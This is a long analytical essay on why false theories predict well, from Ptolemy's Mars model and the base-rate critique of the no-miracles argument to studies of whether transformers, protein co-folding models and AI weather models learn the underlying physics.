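Realists long ignored Ptolemy, perhaps because he built his models to fit the motions they predicted. But Carman and Díez (2015) argue in *Did Ptolemy make novel predictions?* that he made several successful novel predictions using assumptions that later astronomers abandoned.

Carman and Díez's example for Mars is its brightness. The shape of the planet's backward loops does not determine which way it goes round its epicycle, so Ptolemy chose the direction that gave the right changes in speed. With that direction, Mars is closest to the Earth midway through its backward motion and should look brightest then, as it does. Carman and Díez argue from the historical record that Ptolemy did not use the brightness to build the model.

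Díez and colleagues add the more detailed prediction that Mars should come closer to the Earth at some oppositions than at others, because the Earth is not at the centre of the deferent. With Ptolemy's numbers, the distance is 0.9 − 0.658 = 0.242 of the deferent's radius at the closest and 1.1 − 0.658 = 0.442 at the farthest, a ratio of 1.8. The true ratio is also about 1.8. They claim that this prediction must be novel because nobody could see the difference without a modern telescope. Seeing the change in the size of the planet's disc does require one, but seeing the change in its brightness does not. Mars is about five times as bright at its best oppositions as at its worst, so it is brighter than Sirius at some and fainter at others. An ancient observer could have noticed this, though whether Ptolemy used it is a separate question.

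Díez and colleagues' main conclusion is that Kepler kept too little of Ptolemy's theory for a realist to explain its predictive success. They transform Kepler's model into Ptolemy's in six steps and find no shared part that is both substantial and sufficient for the predictions. A realist would naturally point to the relative positions of the Earth, the Sun and Mars, since Ptolemy's circles are a rearrangement of the real orbits. Díez and colleagues reply that observations already imply those positions, so any later theory that fits the observations must keep them.

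This reply is not convincing. Observations of longitude give only directions, which do not determine distances. Ptolemy's model of the Moon got the longitudes roughly right and the distances badly wrong. His model of Mars also got the changes in distance right. These changes produce the prediction about brightness, and Kepler kept them. So the case is less of a problem for realists than it looks, at least for those who need only the geometry to be right and do not need the epicycle to exist.

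### Survival, and the missing count

In 1980, Bas van Fraassen offered an explanation of why scientific theories succeed that doesn't require them to be true. Scientists drop theories that predict badly, so the ones still in use predict well. Similarly, the animals alive today are good at avoiding predators because those that weren't have died out.

Selection explains why our present theories have good records, but not why they should do well on anything new. Imagine 1,024 theories whose predictions for ten yes-or-no experiments are random. On average, one of them will get all ten right. If scientists keep only that one, they will have a theory with a perfect record and a 50 per cent chance of being right about the eleventh experiment. Selection alone therefore cannot explain why some theories keep making correct novel predictions after scientists have chosen them.

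How strongly a record of accurate predictions supports a theory depends on the base rate, which is the share of candidate theories that are true. Magnus and Callender (2004), in *Realist Ennui and the Base Rate Fallacy*, argue that both Putnam's argument and the pessimistic induction leave this number out. They use the comparison of a medical test. Suppose 1 person in 1,000 has a disease, and the test always detects it but also gives a positive result for 5 per cent of healthy people. Out of 1,000 people, about 51 will test positive, and only one of them will be ill. Someone who tests positive therefore has only about a 2 per cent chance of having the disease, even though the test is quite accurate.

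Suppose that 95 per cent of true theories succeed and only 5 per cent of false ones do. The chance that a successful theory is true still depends on what proportion of scientists' theories are true.

| Share of all theories that are true | Chance that a successful theory is true |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 95% |
| 1 in 10 | 68% |
| 1 in 100 | 16% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2% |

Nobody knows which row we are in. If realists had another way to find out, they would not need the miracle argument. Laudan's side has the same problem. Suppose he was right that six out of seven successful past theories were false. With the figures above, that would happen if about 1 in 115 past theories was true, even though a true theory is 19 times as likely to succeed as a false one. If scientists now come up with true theories more often than they used to, the past failures are weak evidence about present theories.

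Some philosophers think the argument can be saved. *The ‘No Miracles Argument’ Does Not Commit The Base Rate Fallacy* (2019) objects that realists defend only well-established theories, not all current ones. But Magnus and Callender had already pointed out that scientists accept theories largely because they are successful, so the success of accepted theories shows little about whether successful theories tend to be true. Dawid and Hartmann (2017), in *The No Miracles Argument without the Base Rate Fallacy*, defend a version that starts from how often the theories in a field succeed. If half of them do, and only 5 per cent of false ones would, then nearly half of the field's theories must be true. The reasoning is valid, but it requires counting the failures too, including ideas that were never published. Magnus and Callender doubt that anyone could do this fairly.

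They recommend arguing about particular things instead, such as atoms, using the evidence for each. They point out that William Thomson defended caloric until specific arguments and experiments changed his mind.

### Five reasons for success

The false theories in these cases worked for at least five different reasons. The reason a theory works matters to anyone who wants to use it for something new, because it determines how the theory's predictions fail.

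| Why the false theory worked | Case | What would spoil its predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Its structure is equivalent to that of the true theory | Fresnel's reflection equations | Conditions where the two structures differ |
| Calibration absorbed the error | Galileo's beam | A change that alters the error, such as a hollow beam |
| Errors cancelled | Sommerfeld's formula, if Keppeler is right | Anything that affects one error and not the other |
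| The output hardly depends on the mechanism | Carnot's limit | Asking for a different output, such as the heat reaching the condenser |
| People kept what fitted and dropped the rest | Tide tables, which any buyer could check twice a day | A change in conditions after the choice |

Sommerfeld's theory failed in the way the table suggests. A magnetic field acts on an electron's spin as well as its motion, and physicists using the theory had trouble explaining how magnetic fields affect hydrogen's spectral lines.

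The reasons can also combine, as structure and calibration did in Ptolemy's circles. Much of the accuracy of tide tables comes from calibration, and survival explains only why the better methods stayed in use.

A novel prediction helps to separate the reasons. Calibration and survival can explain why a theory matches the kind of fact that people used to fit or choose it, but not why it would correctly predict a bright spot in a shadow or a lower freezing point under pressure. When such a prediction succeeds, there is probably another reason, though not necessarily equivalent structure. Sommerfeld's formula also worked for helium atoms that had lost one of their two electrons, but nobody could tell from that success whether he had the right structure or two errors that cancelled.

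To find that out, someone has to change the assumptions one at a time and derive the result again. If the result stays the same, as Carnot's limit did when Clausius dropped the assumption that heat is indestructible, then its success is no evidence for the assumption that changed. If the result becomes wrong and a second change corrects it, the original success may have come from errors that cancelled. Physicists could run this check on Sommerfeld's theory because he had written down every step, but they did not have the second correction, electron spin, until 1925.

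## When a neural network learns to predict orbits, what has it learned?

A trained neural network has no derivation like Sommerfeld's, so researchers have to find out by experiment what it has learned. Planetary orbits are a good test because physicists already know the laws that govern them. A network might predict a planet's next position from the shape of its orbit, as Kepler could, or from the force on it, as Newton could. It might also rely on a patchwork of rules that no astronomer would recognise.

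### Ten million simulated solar systems

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) ran such an experiment in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, using a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models. A transformer takes a sequence of tokens, which are items from a fixed list, and gives a probability for each possible next token. In a language model the tokens are words or parts of words, but here they were positions. The researchers divided the range of each coordinate, from −50 to 50 astronomical units (AU, the Earth's distance from the Sun), into 7,000 bins about 0.014 AU wide. The network received only the bins' labels.

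The researchers simulated 10 million solar systems, each with one star and up to ten planets, and recorded the planets' positions at intervals of a week or six months. They trained a network with 109 million weights on the resulting 20 billion tokens. The simulation left out the planets' gravitational pull on each other, so every planet moved on an exact ellipse.

The network's predictions had an R² above 0.9999 on solar systems that were not in the training data. R² compares a model's squared errors with those from always guessing the average, and is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than the average. At 0.9999, the typical error is 1 per cent of the spread in the positions. One step ahead, the network's typical error was about 78 times smaller than the error from assuming the planet had not moved, and a hundred steps ahead it was about 33 times smaller.

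### A test based on what the network learns easily

Vafa and colleagues reasoned that if a network predicts orbits by working out certain facts about the planets, it should quickly learn other things that depend on the same facts. Similarly, astronomers could apply Newton's theory to comets and tides as well as planets. The researchers call their method an inductive bias probe because it measures which patterns the network tends to learn from only a few examples.

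The method is easiest to follow in a puzzle the researchers also used. An agent starts on the first of five squares in a row and can move right, move left or stay. The moves right, right, left take it to the second square, and so do right, stay, stay. The researchers trained networks to predict legal moves, then randomly gave each square a 0 or a 1. They fine-tuned each network (trained it further on a new task) with 100 sequences of moves, each paired with the digit of the square where it ended.

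If a network keeps track of the square, it should give the same digit for any two sequences that end in the same place. One score measures how well it does this, and a second measures how well it separates sequences that end in different places. In both, 1 is perfect and 0 is the score of an uninformative model. The scores are averages over 100 random sets of digits. The transformer's top-ranked next move had been legal every time, but the transformer scored only 0.48 on the first measure and 0.68 on the second. An older type of network, the LSTM, scored 0.78 and 0.92.

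A planet's situation varies continuously, so the orbit test needed a more general version. In Newton's theory, the state of a planet and its star consists of their relative position, their relative velocity and their masses. The researchers made 100 small datasets, each with a different quantity calculated from the state, and fine-tuned a separate copy of the network on each. For two inputs x and x′, they then calculated

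I(x, x′) = −average over datasets D of [m_D(x) − m_D(x′)]²

where m_D(x) is the output for x from the copy fine-tuned on dataset D. If I is close to zero, the copies treat the two inputs alike. The researchers also calculated this quantity for an oracle, a simple model to which they gave the true state. Calling the oracle's value I\*, the probe is

IB(s₁, s₂) = average of I(x, x′) over pairs with s₁ ≤ I\*(x, x′) ≤ s₂

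If a network learned from examples as the oracle does, this average would lie between s₁ and s₂ for every narrow range. The orbit network's averages fell far outside these bounds. Its outputs were similar for very different states and different for nearly identical ones.

### Five formulas for gravity

Vafa and colleagues then tested the network on gravity directly. Newton's law gives the force between a planet and its star as

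F = Gm₁m₂/r²

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses and r is the distance between them. The researchers fine-tuned the network on the eight planets of our solar system, giving it the true force at 1 per cent of the positions. Its predictions for the other positions were poor, although getting the direction right requires only an arrow from the planet to the Sun.

They also fine-tuned the network to predict the strength of the force across 10,000 simulated systems. To find out what rule the predictions followed, they used symbolic regression, in which a program searches for a short formula that fits a set of numbers. They ran the search on five samples of predictions.

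| Sample | Formula found for the force |
|---|---|
| 1 | [sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45] / (1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

None of these resembles Newton's law, and three of them leave out distance. For comparison, the researchers ran the same search on predictions from an oracle that had the true masses, positions and velocities and predicted each force from the two most similar cases in the training data. This time the search recovered Newton's law for all five samples.

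Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample, but the evidence supports a weaker claim. All five samples were random draws from one test set, and one fine-tuned network with fixed weights made all the predictions, so it must have been computing a single function. The five formulas are probably bad summaries of a function too complicated for any short formula. The network still clearly failed to apply Newton's law.

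A planet's path does not reveal its mass, which could have made the test unfair. A heavy planet and a light one follow almost the same orbit around a much heavier star, but the force on the heavy one is greater. The researchers therefore included two known forces from each test system in the training data. Only the distance changes within a system, so one known force is enough to work out the rest. They also trained a second network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where the motion of each body does reveal the masses. The formula from that network was m₁/e^r, which gives a force that correctly weakens with distance but is otherwise wrong.

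In a smaller test, they gave three language models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) a planet's position at 450 times and the force on it at ten of those times, without saying that the numbers were forces. The models had to predict the other 440 numbers. Most of the answers were poor, though someone who guessed the inverse-square law could have worked out all of them. This is weak evidence about today's language models, because the test covered only five solar systems and newer models have since overtaken these three.

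### Wrong boards with the right moves

Vafa and colleagues found a more informative kind of error in Othello, a game in which two players place discs on an 8-by-8 board and flip any opposing discs they trap in a line. They trained networks on only the lists of moves from 20 million games. The transformer's top-ranked next move was legal 99.9 per cent of the time. When the researchers fine-tuned networks to reproduce the board, the results often contained mistakes, but the incorrect boards frequently had exactly the same legal moves as the real ones.

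The original training had penalised the networks only for predicting wrong moves, so it did little to make them distinguish boards that allow the same moves. The probe's scores fit this explanation. The transformer scored 0.46 at separating different boards with the same legal moves, and 0.63 at separating boards with different legal moves. Similarly, Ptolemy fitted his model of the Moon to its directions, and the model gave badly wrong distances.

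Other researchers had already found strong evidence that such networks keep track of the board. They used a different kind of probe, a small model trained to read a fact from a network's internal numbers. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) introduced the Othello test for transformers and reported that a network's internal state contains the board position. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) gives those probes' error rate as 1.7 per cent, compared with 26.2 per cent on a network with random weights.

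Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, showed that a simpler tool, a linear probe, was enough. It multiplies each internal number by a fixed weight and adds up the results. The probe correctly classified only about 75 per cent of squares when the categories were black, white and empty, but up to 99.6 per cent when they were the current player's, the opponent's and empty.

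A probe can find information that the network never uses, so Nanda and colleagues also altered the network's internal record of the board. They added a fixed set of numbers at each layer to change the owner of one disc, then checked whether the predicted moves were legal on the altered board. The predictions averaged 0.10 errors, compared with 2.72 when they left the network unaltered. The network therefore used its record of the board to predict moves.

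This is compatible with what Vafa and colleagues found. Nanda and colleagues noticed that from about the thirtieth move on, the network often got all the legal moves right at an earlier layer than it got the whole board right. Late in the game, it can apparently find the moves without the full board. The two groups' tests also used very different amounts of data. Nanda and colleagues trained their linear probes on 3.5 million games, while the inductive bias probe fine-tunes a network on only 100 examples at a time.

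The Othello results also cast some doubt on the inductive bias probe. Vafa and colleagues report that networks that scored better on it were also better at learning new tasks that depend on the board. But a transformer with no training on Othello scored about the same as the trained one at treating identical boards alike (0.71 against 0.70), and higher at separating different boards (0.84 against 0.62). When the researchers taught both to judge which player had more discs, the trained transformer was right 96 per cent of the time and the other only 75 per cent. The trained network had learned something useful about the board that the probe did not detect.

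### Ellipses from a hundred points, forces from two

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced part of the failure on gravity to the 7,000 bins. A transformer represents each token by a list of numbers called an embedding, which starts out random. Bins 3,500 and 3,501 are next to each other in space, but at the start of training their embeddings are no more alike than those of any other two bins. The network has to learn from examples which bins are close together.

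Liu and colleagues used a linear probe to check how well the network of Vafa and colleagues had learned coordinates. The best weighted sum of the embedding's numbers reproduced the true coordinate with an R² of about 0.86. Over a range of 100 AU, that is a typical error of about 11 AU, more than the distance from the Sun to Saturn. Liu and colleagues call the poor map a deal-breaker, because the network needs distances to calculate gravity.

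The network must contain the positions in some form that the linear probe could not read, because its own predictions were off by less than 1 per cent of the spread in positions, while the probe's readings were off by 37 per cent. Liu and colleagues accept that this is possible. Their finding still helps to explain the force test. If the network does not treat neighbouring bins as similar, learning the force at one position does little to help it predict the force at a neighbouring one.

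In smaller experiments with sine waves, Liu and colleagues measured how the quality of the map depends on the number of bins, V, and the number of training tokens, D. The shortfall from a perfect map, 1 − R², was roughly proportional to V^1.33/D^1.15, so doubling the number of bins requires about 2.2 times as much data to keep the map equally good.

Liu and colleagues then removed the bins and had the network read and predict the coordinates as ordinary numbers. Vafa and colleagues had found that this worked less well, and Liu and colleagues found out why. To predict many steps ahead, the network has to use its own earlier predictions as inputs, and small errors build up until the predicted planet falls into the Sun or flies away. Adding random noise to the past positions during training taught the network to correct for slightly wrong inputs. With the right amount of noise, the version without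 bins was more accurate than the version with bins at every training set size they tried.

Finally, they varied how many past positions the network could use for each prediction, and used linear probes to look for information about the gravitational force and about the size, shape and direction of the planet's ellipse.

| Past positions available | R² for the ellipse | R² for the force | Long-range predictions |
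|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 0.998 | about 0.9 | more accurate |
| 2 | about 0.9 | about 0.999 | less accurate |

The result for two positions is less surprising than it looks. Newton's laws lead to a simple rule for the next position:

next ≈ 2 × current − previous − (GM/r³) × current × Δt²

A planet's next position is approximately 2x_now − x_previous − GM·x_now·Δt²/r³, where positions are measured from the star, G is the gravitational constant, M is the star's mass, r is the current distance and Δt is the time between positions. The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last is the effect of the star's pull. In a circular orbit of radius 1, in the units Liu and colleagues used, GM is 1 and Δt is 0.2. If the planet is now at x = 1 and was at x = 0.9801 one step ago, a straight line would take it to 1.0199. Gravity reduces this by 0.04 to 0.9799, close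 to the true value of 0.9801. A network given only two positions can predict the next one this accurately only if it calculates something equivalent to the last term, so a probe is likely to find the force in the network.

Two positions give the planet's velocity but no information about how strongly the star pulls, so they were enough only because every star in these simulations had the same mass. In the data of Vafa and colleagues, the heaviest stars had ten times the mass of the lightest, so a network limited to two positions could not have determined the strength of the pull.

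With 100 positions, the network can fit an ellipse instead. Three exact positions are enough to fix an ellipse if the Sun's position at the focus is known, and the rest help average out the noise. Liu and colleagues attribute the better long-range predictions to this resistance to noise. Rounding positions to bins would make a calculation based on forces harder still. The Sun's pull changes the Earth's weekly step by only about 0.0145 AU from one week to the next, the width of a single bin. For Jupiter the change is 27 times smaller, so a few successive positions would not show it.

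### Kepler's description and Newton's state

In a blog post about this work, *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?*, Liu argues that several world models can predict the same motion equally well. People, for example, can predict where a ball will land without solving Newton's equations. On this view, the transformer in the original study had learned Kepler's laws instead of Newton's. That is plausible but unproven, because the probes found ellipses in the redesigned network, and Liu and colleagues report only the poor map of positions for the original one.

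If the original network had learned ellipses, it could still have failed the inductive bias probe. Anyone who knows a star's mass can convert a planet's position and velocity into the size, shape and orientation of its ellipse and the planet's place on it, and back again. The two descriptions contain the same information, but situations that look similar in one can look different in the other.

Suppose a planet's orbit has an eccentricity of 0.5. At its closest point to the star, the planet is a third as far away as at its farthest point, moves three times as fast and is heading in the opposite direction. The planet's states at these two points are very different in Newton's description, but three of the four numbers in Kepler's are the same because the planet is still on the same ellipse. The probe used quantities calculated from Newton's state, so it would penalise a network for treating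 the two moments as similar.

Vafa and colleagues acknowledge that having to choose a world model in advance is a limitation of their method. For orbits, they did not run the probe with an elliptical model. It is harder to blame the choice of world model for the network's failure on the force test. The force depends on distance, which anyone can calculate from the ellipse and the planet's place on it, so a network with that information in a usable form should have been able to learn the force from a few examples.

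Liu and colleagues used linear probes to show that a network encodes the ellipse or the force, but they did not alter either encoding to see whether the predictions changed, as Nanda and colleagues did with the Othello board. They note that a probe can find only what a researcher has thought to look for, and that a network can encode force without producing an equation for it.

The two studies therefore disagree less than their titles suggest. A linear probe measures whether information is easy to read from the network, given plenty of examples. Fine-tuning on a small dataset measures whether the network uses that information when it learns something new. The Othello transformer seems to pass the first test and do badly on the second, and an orbit network could do the same.

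Even if a network has learned only ellipses, it has learned a true description of how a planet moves around a single star, whereas Ptolemy's epicycles were false. The description is incomplete because it leaves out the cause.

The training data also did not favor Newton's theory over Kepler's laws. In both studies, each planet moved as if it and its star were alone. Kepler's laws describe such motion perfectly, so learning the law of gravity could not have improved a network's predictions. Newton's theory showed its value in other cases, such as when an unseen planet pulled Uranus off its ellipse. In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?*, Vafa says the team asked whether AI had already made the leap from predictions to world models, not whether it could. For this network the answer seems to be no, at least for Newton's model. Liu suggests training on more varied motion,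 including chaotic motion, which a simple curve cannot fit.

### Building in some of the physics

A network can recover the law of gravity if its designers supply enough of the physics. *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning* (Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues, 2022) trained a network on 30 years of positions for 31 bodies, the Sun, the planets and the larger moons. For each pair of bodies, the network calculates an interaction that serves as a force. The design makes the interaction equal and opposite for the two bodies, as Newton's third law requires. The network then adds up the interactions on each body and divides the total by an adjustable number to get the body's acceleration. By Newton's second law, that number is the body's mass.

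The network therefore had to learn only how the force depends on the masses and the distance. Symbolic regression on 500 of its interactions gave Newton's law of gravitation. The researchers refitted the masses using the formula, which then predicted the orbits far more accurately than the network had. They add that the formula should work at any scale, while the network is accurate only for inputs like those in its training data.

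This is a much easier problem than the one Vafa and colleagues set. The researchers trained the network on accelerations, which they had calculated from the data, so it did not have to discover that acceleration matters. The method did recover the law from the positions, but a NASA service had calculated those positions from gravitational models fitted to observations, whereas Kepler used raw sightings.

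Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) later tried adding smaller pieces of physics to a transformer in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*. Their network was about the same size as that of Vafa and colleagues and also used 7,000 bins. They trained it on 100,000 systems with one planet each, then fine-tuned it with 25 known forces per orbit. They scored the predicted directions by the cosine of the angle between the predicted and true force, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for a right angle.

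The plain network averaged 0.34, equivalent to an error of about 70°. The researchers then changed it to predict movements relative to the star, and added a training task that linked each movement of the planet to the change in the network's internal state. These changes raised the average to 0.54, or about 57°, which is still poor. The improvement comes from a single training run.

Christou and colleagues also trained the plain network to output each planet's angular momentum, which stays constant along an orbit. With this addition, the average squared error in position across three training runs was 0.14 AU² rather than 1.08, though the plain network's results varied enormously between runs. In a later five-run comparison, this version beat the plain network every time. It beat a network trained to output a non-constant quantity in only three of the five runs, so the benefit may not come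 entirely from the conservation law.

The training task that improved the force directions also reduced the squared position error of the network with relative movements from 0.20 to 0.14 AU². But the angular momentum of its predicted orbits drifted more, by 0.73 instead of 0.45 on the researchers' scale. For a single planet, constant angular momentum amounts to Kepler's area law, so the predicted orbits also followed that law less closely.

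## How do accurate scientific networks behave outside the cases they were trained on?

The orbit networks worked on simulated planets whose laws the researchers already knew. Other networks do practical scientific work, such as predicting how drugs attach to proteins or forecasting the weather, and some now match or beat physics-based methods. Researchers have tested both kinds on cases unlike their training data, and some predictions were badly wrong.

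A bad prediction outside the training range can come from a wrong mechanism, missing data, or both. A network has a wrong mechanism if it reaches its answers by some route other than the process in the world, for example by recognising a familiar protein instead of working out which atoms attract each other. Data is missing if the network would have predicted the case correctly had its training set contained similar ones. The error alone does not show which fault is present. Researchers can test for missing data by adding similar examples and training again. They can test for a wrong mechanism by checking whether the network's outputs obey a known physical relationship, even where its main prediction is right.

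### Where a drug sits in a protein

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. Many drugs work by fitting into a pocket in that shape, called the binding site. A co-folding model takes the protein's sequence and the chemical structure of a small molecule, and predicts the positions of all their atoms together. AlphaFold 3, Google DeepMind's model, starts from random positions and moves the atoms step by step towards an arrangement like those in its training data. Its inputs normally include an alignment, a list of related proteins with their matching positions lined up. If two positions tend to change together during evolution, the amino acids there probably touch in the folded protein.

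The usual measure of error is the typical distance between the predicted and measured positions of the molecule's atoms, in ångströms (Å, ten-billionths of a metre). *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics* (Masters, Mahmoud and Lill, 2025) reports that AlphaFold 3 places about 81 per cent of the molecules in a standard test within 2 Å, while the best earlier network placed 38 per cent. When the user specifies the binding site, AlphaFold 3 gets over 93 per cent right and AutoDock Vina, a physics-based program, gets about 60 per cent.

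Masters and colleagues altered binding sites so that the molecule should no longer stay there. Their main example was CDK2, an enzyme that binds ATP, the molecule that supplies energy in cells. ATP has a strong negative charge, and positively charged amino acids hold it in place. In the sequence they gave the models, the researchers replaced all 11 amino acids whose side chains touch the ATP. They did this in three ways:

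- with glycine, which has almost no side chain, to remove the attractions
- with phenylalanine, which is bulky and repels water, to fill the pocket
- with amino acids of very different size and polarity, to reverse the pocket's properties.

Researchers tested AlphaFold 3, RoseTTAFold All-Atom, Chai-1 and Boltz-1. They also ran simulations that calculate the forces between atoms to estimate how likely the ATP was to stay in the altered site.

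| Binding site | Simulated chance that ATP is bound | Co-folding predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | 0.61 | All four models place ATP in the site, with errors from 0.2 to 2.2 Å |
| Glycine | 0.42 | All four keep it there |
| Phenylalanine | 0.00 | Two keep it entirely inside; the others still favour the pocket |
| Reversed properties | 0.00 | The models still place it in the original site |

The glycine result is weak evidence against the models, because the simulated ATP still spent 42 per cent of its time in the site, held by the protein's backbone. The other two changes are much stronger evidence. Several predictions for those changes also contained overlapping atoms, which is physically impossible.

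Masters and colleagues then repeated the changes on 285 protein–molecule complexes, using only AlphaFold 3. Among complexes to which the model gave a confidence score above 80, it placed 78 per cent of the molecules correctly in the natural protein. After the changes, it still put between 42 and 52 per cent in the original position, so the scores gave users little warning of these errors.

In another test, the researchers added methyl groups to glucose one at a time, making it bulkier and less able to bond with its protein. In their simulation, glucose stayed bound 81 per cent of the time with one methyl group and 6 per cent with two. Chai-1 moved the glucose out of the site after the first addition, which the researchers describe as the expected response, although their simulation suggests this was too early. AlphaFold 3 and RoseTTAFold moved it out only gradually, and Boltz-1 kept even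 the fully altered molecule close to the site, so all three responded too late.

### Wrong mechanism, missing examples or misleading input?

Masters and colleagues conclude that the models recognise patterns in the whole protein instead of working out the interactions between atoms. Their results also fit two other explanations.

The researchers point out that a search for related proteins will probably return the same alignment after a handful of changes to the sequence. CDK2 has about 300 amino acids, so most of the input still describes a protein that binds ATP. The models also had hardly any training examples of a molecule staying out of a pocket, because experimenters can measure the structure of a protein with a drug in it only if the drug binds.

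*Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods* supports the missing-data explanation. It reports that the accuracy of current models depends strongly on how similar a test complex is to their training data, and describes scarce data as a major obstacle. But Masters and colleagues found no correlation between the number of training examples and how well AlphaFold 3 responded to the altered sites, which scarcity alone can't easily explain.

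They also tested the protein MEK1 bound to a drug-like molecule, a complex that was in none of the training sets. Three of the four models again kept the molecule in place after every change, while RoseTTAFold failed even with the natural protein. The models had therefore not simply memorised that complex. But MEK1 belongs to the same large family of enzymes as CDK2, so they could have learned from its relatives where such molecules usually sit.

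Masters and colleagues ran the existing models with their default settings, so their study shows that the predictions are physically wrong but does not establish why. Running the models without the alignment would show how much of the error comes from the input, and retraining them with examples of failed binding would show how much comes from missing data.

### Did AlphaFold learn an energy function?

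Proteins generally settle into the shape with the lowest free energy. A program that could calculate the energy of any arrangement of atoms could therefore recognise the right shape, though finding it among all the possible ones would still be hard. According to *Protein Language Models and Structure Prediction* (2022), a survey, Roney and Ovchinnikov found that AlphaFold had learned a highly accurate energy function. They propose that the evolutionary information in the alignment helps the network find a low-energy shape.

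AlphaFold's predictions may rest partly on real physics that nobody programmed into it. An earlier network makes this more plausible. *Energy-based models for atomic-resolution protein conformations* (2020) describes a network trained on measured protein structures to score arrangements of atoms. The network recovered the positions of side chains from their surroundings almost as well as energy functions that specialists had refined for years. It also learned features that matter for calculating molecular energies.

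This evidence is compatible with the failures on altered binding sites. Every protein is built from the same 20 or so amino acids, so the training data contain each of them in a huge number of settings. Drug molecules are far more varied, and most appear in the data rarely or never. A network could therefore learn a good energy function for proteins and a poor one for drugs. Masters and colleagues also cite researchers who concluded that AlphaFold has not learned the physics of protein folding. That need not contradict Roney and Ovchinnikov, because a function may rank finished shapes without describing how a protein reaches them.

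Chemists can also use a separate program to predict binding. *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes* describes earlier searches for new drug molecules in which AlphaFold 2 supplied only the protein's shape and physics-inspired formulas scored how well each molecule fitted it. These searches found about as many molecules, of similar quality, as searches that used measured protein shapes.

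### Weather forecasts learned from the past

A conventional weather model divides the atmosphere into a grid and solves equations for how air moves and heats up. A learned model replaces the equations with a network. Its developers usually train it on data from 1979 onwards in ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) produces by combining observations with a conventional model. Each training example pairs the state of the atmosphere at one time with its state some hours later, often six. To forecast a week ahead in six-hour steps, the network runs 28 times, using each output as the next input. Most learned models still need a conventional system to work out the starting state from observations.

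The best learned models are now more accurate than ECMWF's own on most measures. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, compared two Google models with ECMWF's ensemble, a set of forecasts from slightly different starting states. For temperatures over land three days ahead, WeatherNext 2 scored 25 per cent better and WeatherGen 17 per cent better. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, tested the network behind WeatherNext 2 on tropical cyclones. It forecast the storm's position better than ECMWF's ensemble for about 90 per cent of the 41 storms compared from 2025, but it underestimated the strongest winds.

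### Training without the strongest storms

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, tested how well a network forecasts strong storms when such storms are missing from its training data. (A gray swan is a physically possible event that is absent from the record.) They used FourCastNet, an early learned model that needed little enough computing power that they could train it repeatedly. For one training set, they removed every sample in which the air pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals; normal pressure is about 1,013. This removed nearly all storms of Categories 3 to 5, along with a quarter of the data. For comparison, they made another set of the same size by removing samples at random but keeping the strong storms. They then tested the networks on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to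 2023, whose pressure fell below 970 hectopascals.

Networks trained on strong storms predicted such storms fairly well, though they slightly underestimated their strength. Networks trained without strong storms rarely predicted pressures below 980 hectopascals. When researchers started a forecast with a storm already stronger than any these networks had trained on, the networks predicted that it would weaken. They still forecast storm paths and ordinary global weather about as well as the other networks, so the usual scores did not reveal the problem.

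Sun and colleagues also trained networks on data with strong storms removed from only one ocean basin. Networks trained without strong North Atlantic storms still predicted that Atlantic storms would intensify, often to well below 970 hectopascals. The same was true of the western Pacific, where the forecasts for 3 of the 13 storms were about as good as those of the fully trained networks. FourCastNet had therefore learned something about strong storms that it could apply in another ocean.

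The transfer worked only between similar storms. Cyclones outside the tropics often have equally low pressure and remained in every training set, but they did not help. They get their energy from contrasts between warm and cold air, whereas tropical cyclones get it from condensing water vapour, and the relationship between wind and pressure differs between the two types.

Restoring the missing storms restored the forecasts, so missing data caused this failure. But the researchers also checked a physical relationship inside the storms. Above the lowest layer of air, the inward push of the pressure on the circling wind balances its tendency to fly outwards:

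g × (slope of the pressure surface) = V²/r + fV

Here g is the acceleration due to gravity, V the wind speed, r the distance from the storm's centre and f a measure of the effect of the Earth's rotation. At a latitude of 20°, where the wind is 50 metres a second 50 kilometres from the centre, a surface of equal pressure should rise by about 5.4 metres for each kilometre outwards. ERA5 satisfies this rule, but FourCastNet's forecasts broke it within about 200 kilometres of the centre. The networks trained on every storm broke it about as badly as the others.

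FourCastNet's mechanism was therefore wrong even when it forecast intensity well. Sun and colleagues infer that forcing the network to satisfy the balance might not fix its failure on storms unlike those in its training data. A conventional model depends less on examples of Category 5 storms because the same equations of motion apply to weak and strong storms.

### Twice the previous record in Dubai

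In April 2024 a storm brought Dubai far more rain than the training data contained for the region. The 12-hour total, averaged over a 100-kilometre square, reached 60 millimetres; the previous maximum was 33. In *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2026) found that two learned weather models, Google DeepMind's GraphCast and ECMWF's AIFS, predicted more than 50 millimetres five days ahead.

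A network could do this by extrapolating from weaker storms around Dubai, or by applying what it had learned from equally heavy storms of the same type elsewhere, which the researchers call translocation. To test which GraphCast did, they trained it further on data in which they had capped the rain from similar storms outside Dubai at 30 millimetres. Its rain forecast for Dubai then fell to slightly above 30 millimetres, although it still predicted the winds and pressures correctly.

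This result is weaker evidence for translocation than the researchers take it to be, because capping the rain falsified the training data. The altered data imply that storms of this kind never bring more than 30 millimetres, so even a network that had learned a sound general rule for rainfall would have unlearned it. The experiment does show that training on storms elsewhere affects the forecast for Dubai. The earlier cyclone experiment is better evidence that a network could not extrapolate, because that one involved deleting examples without falsifying any.

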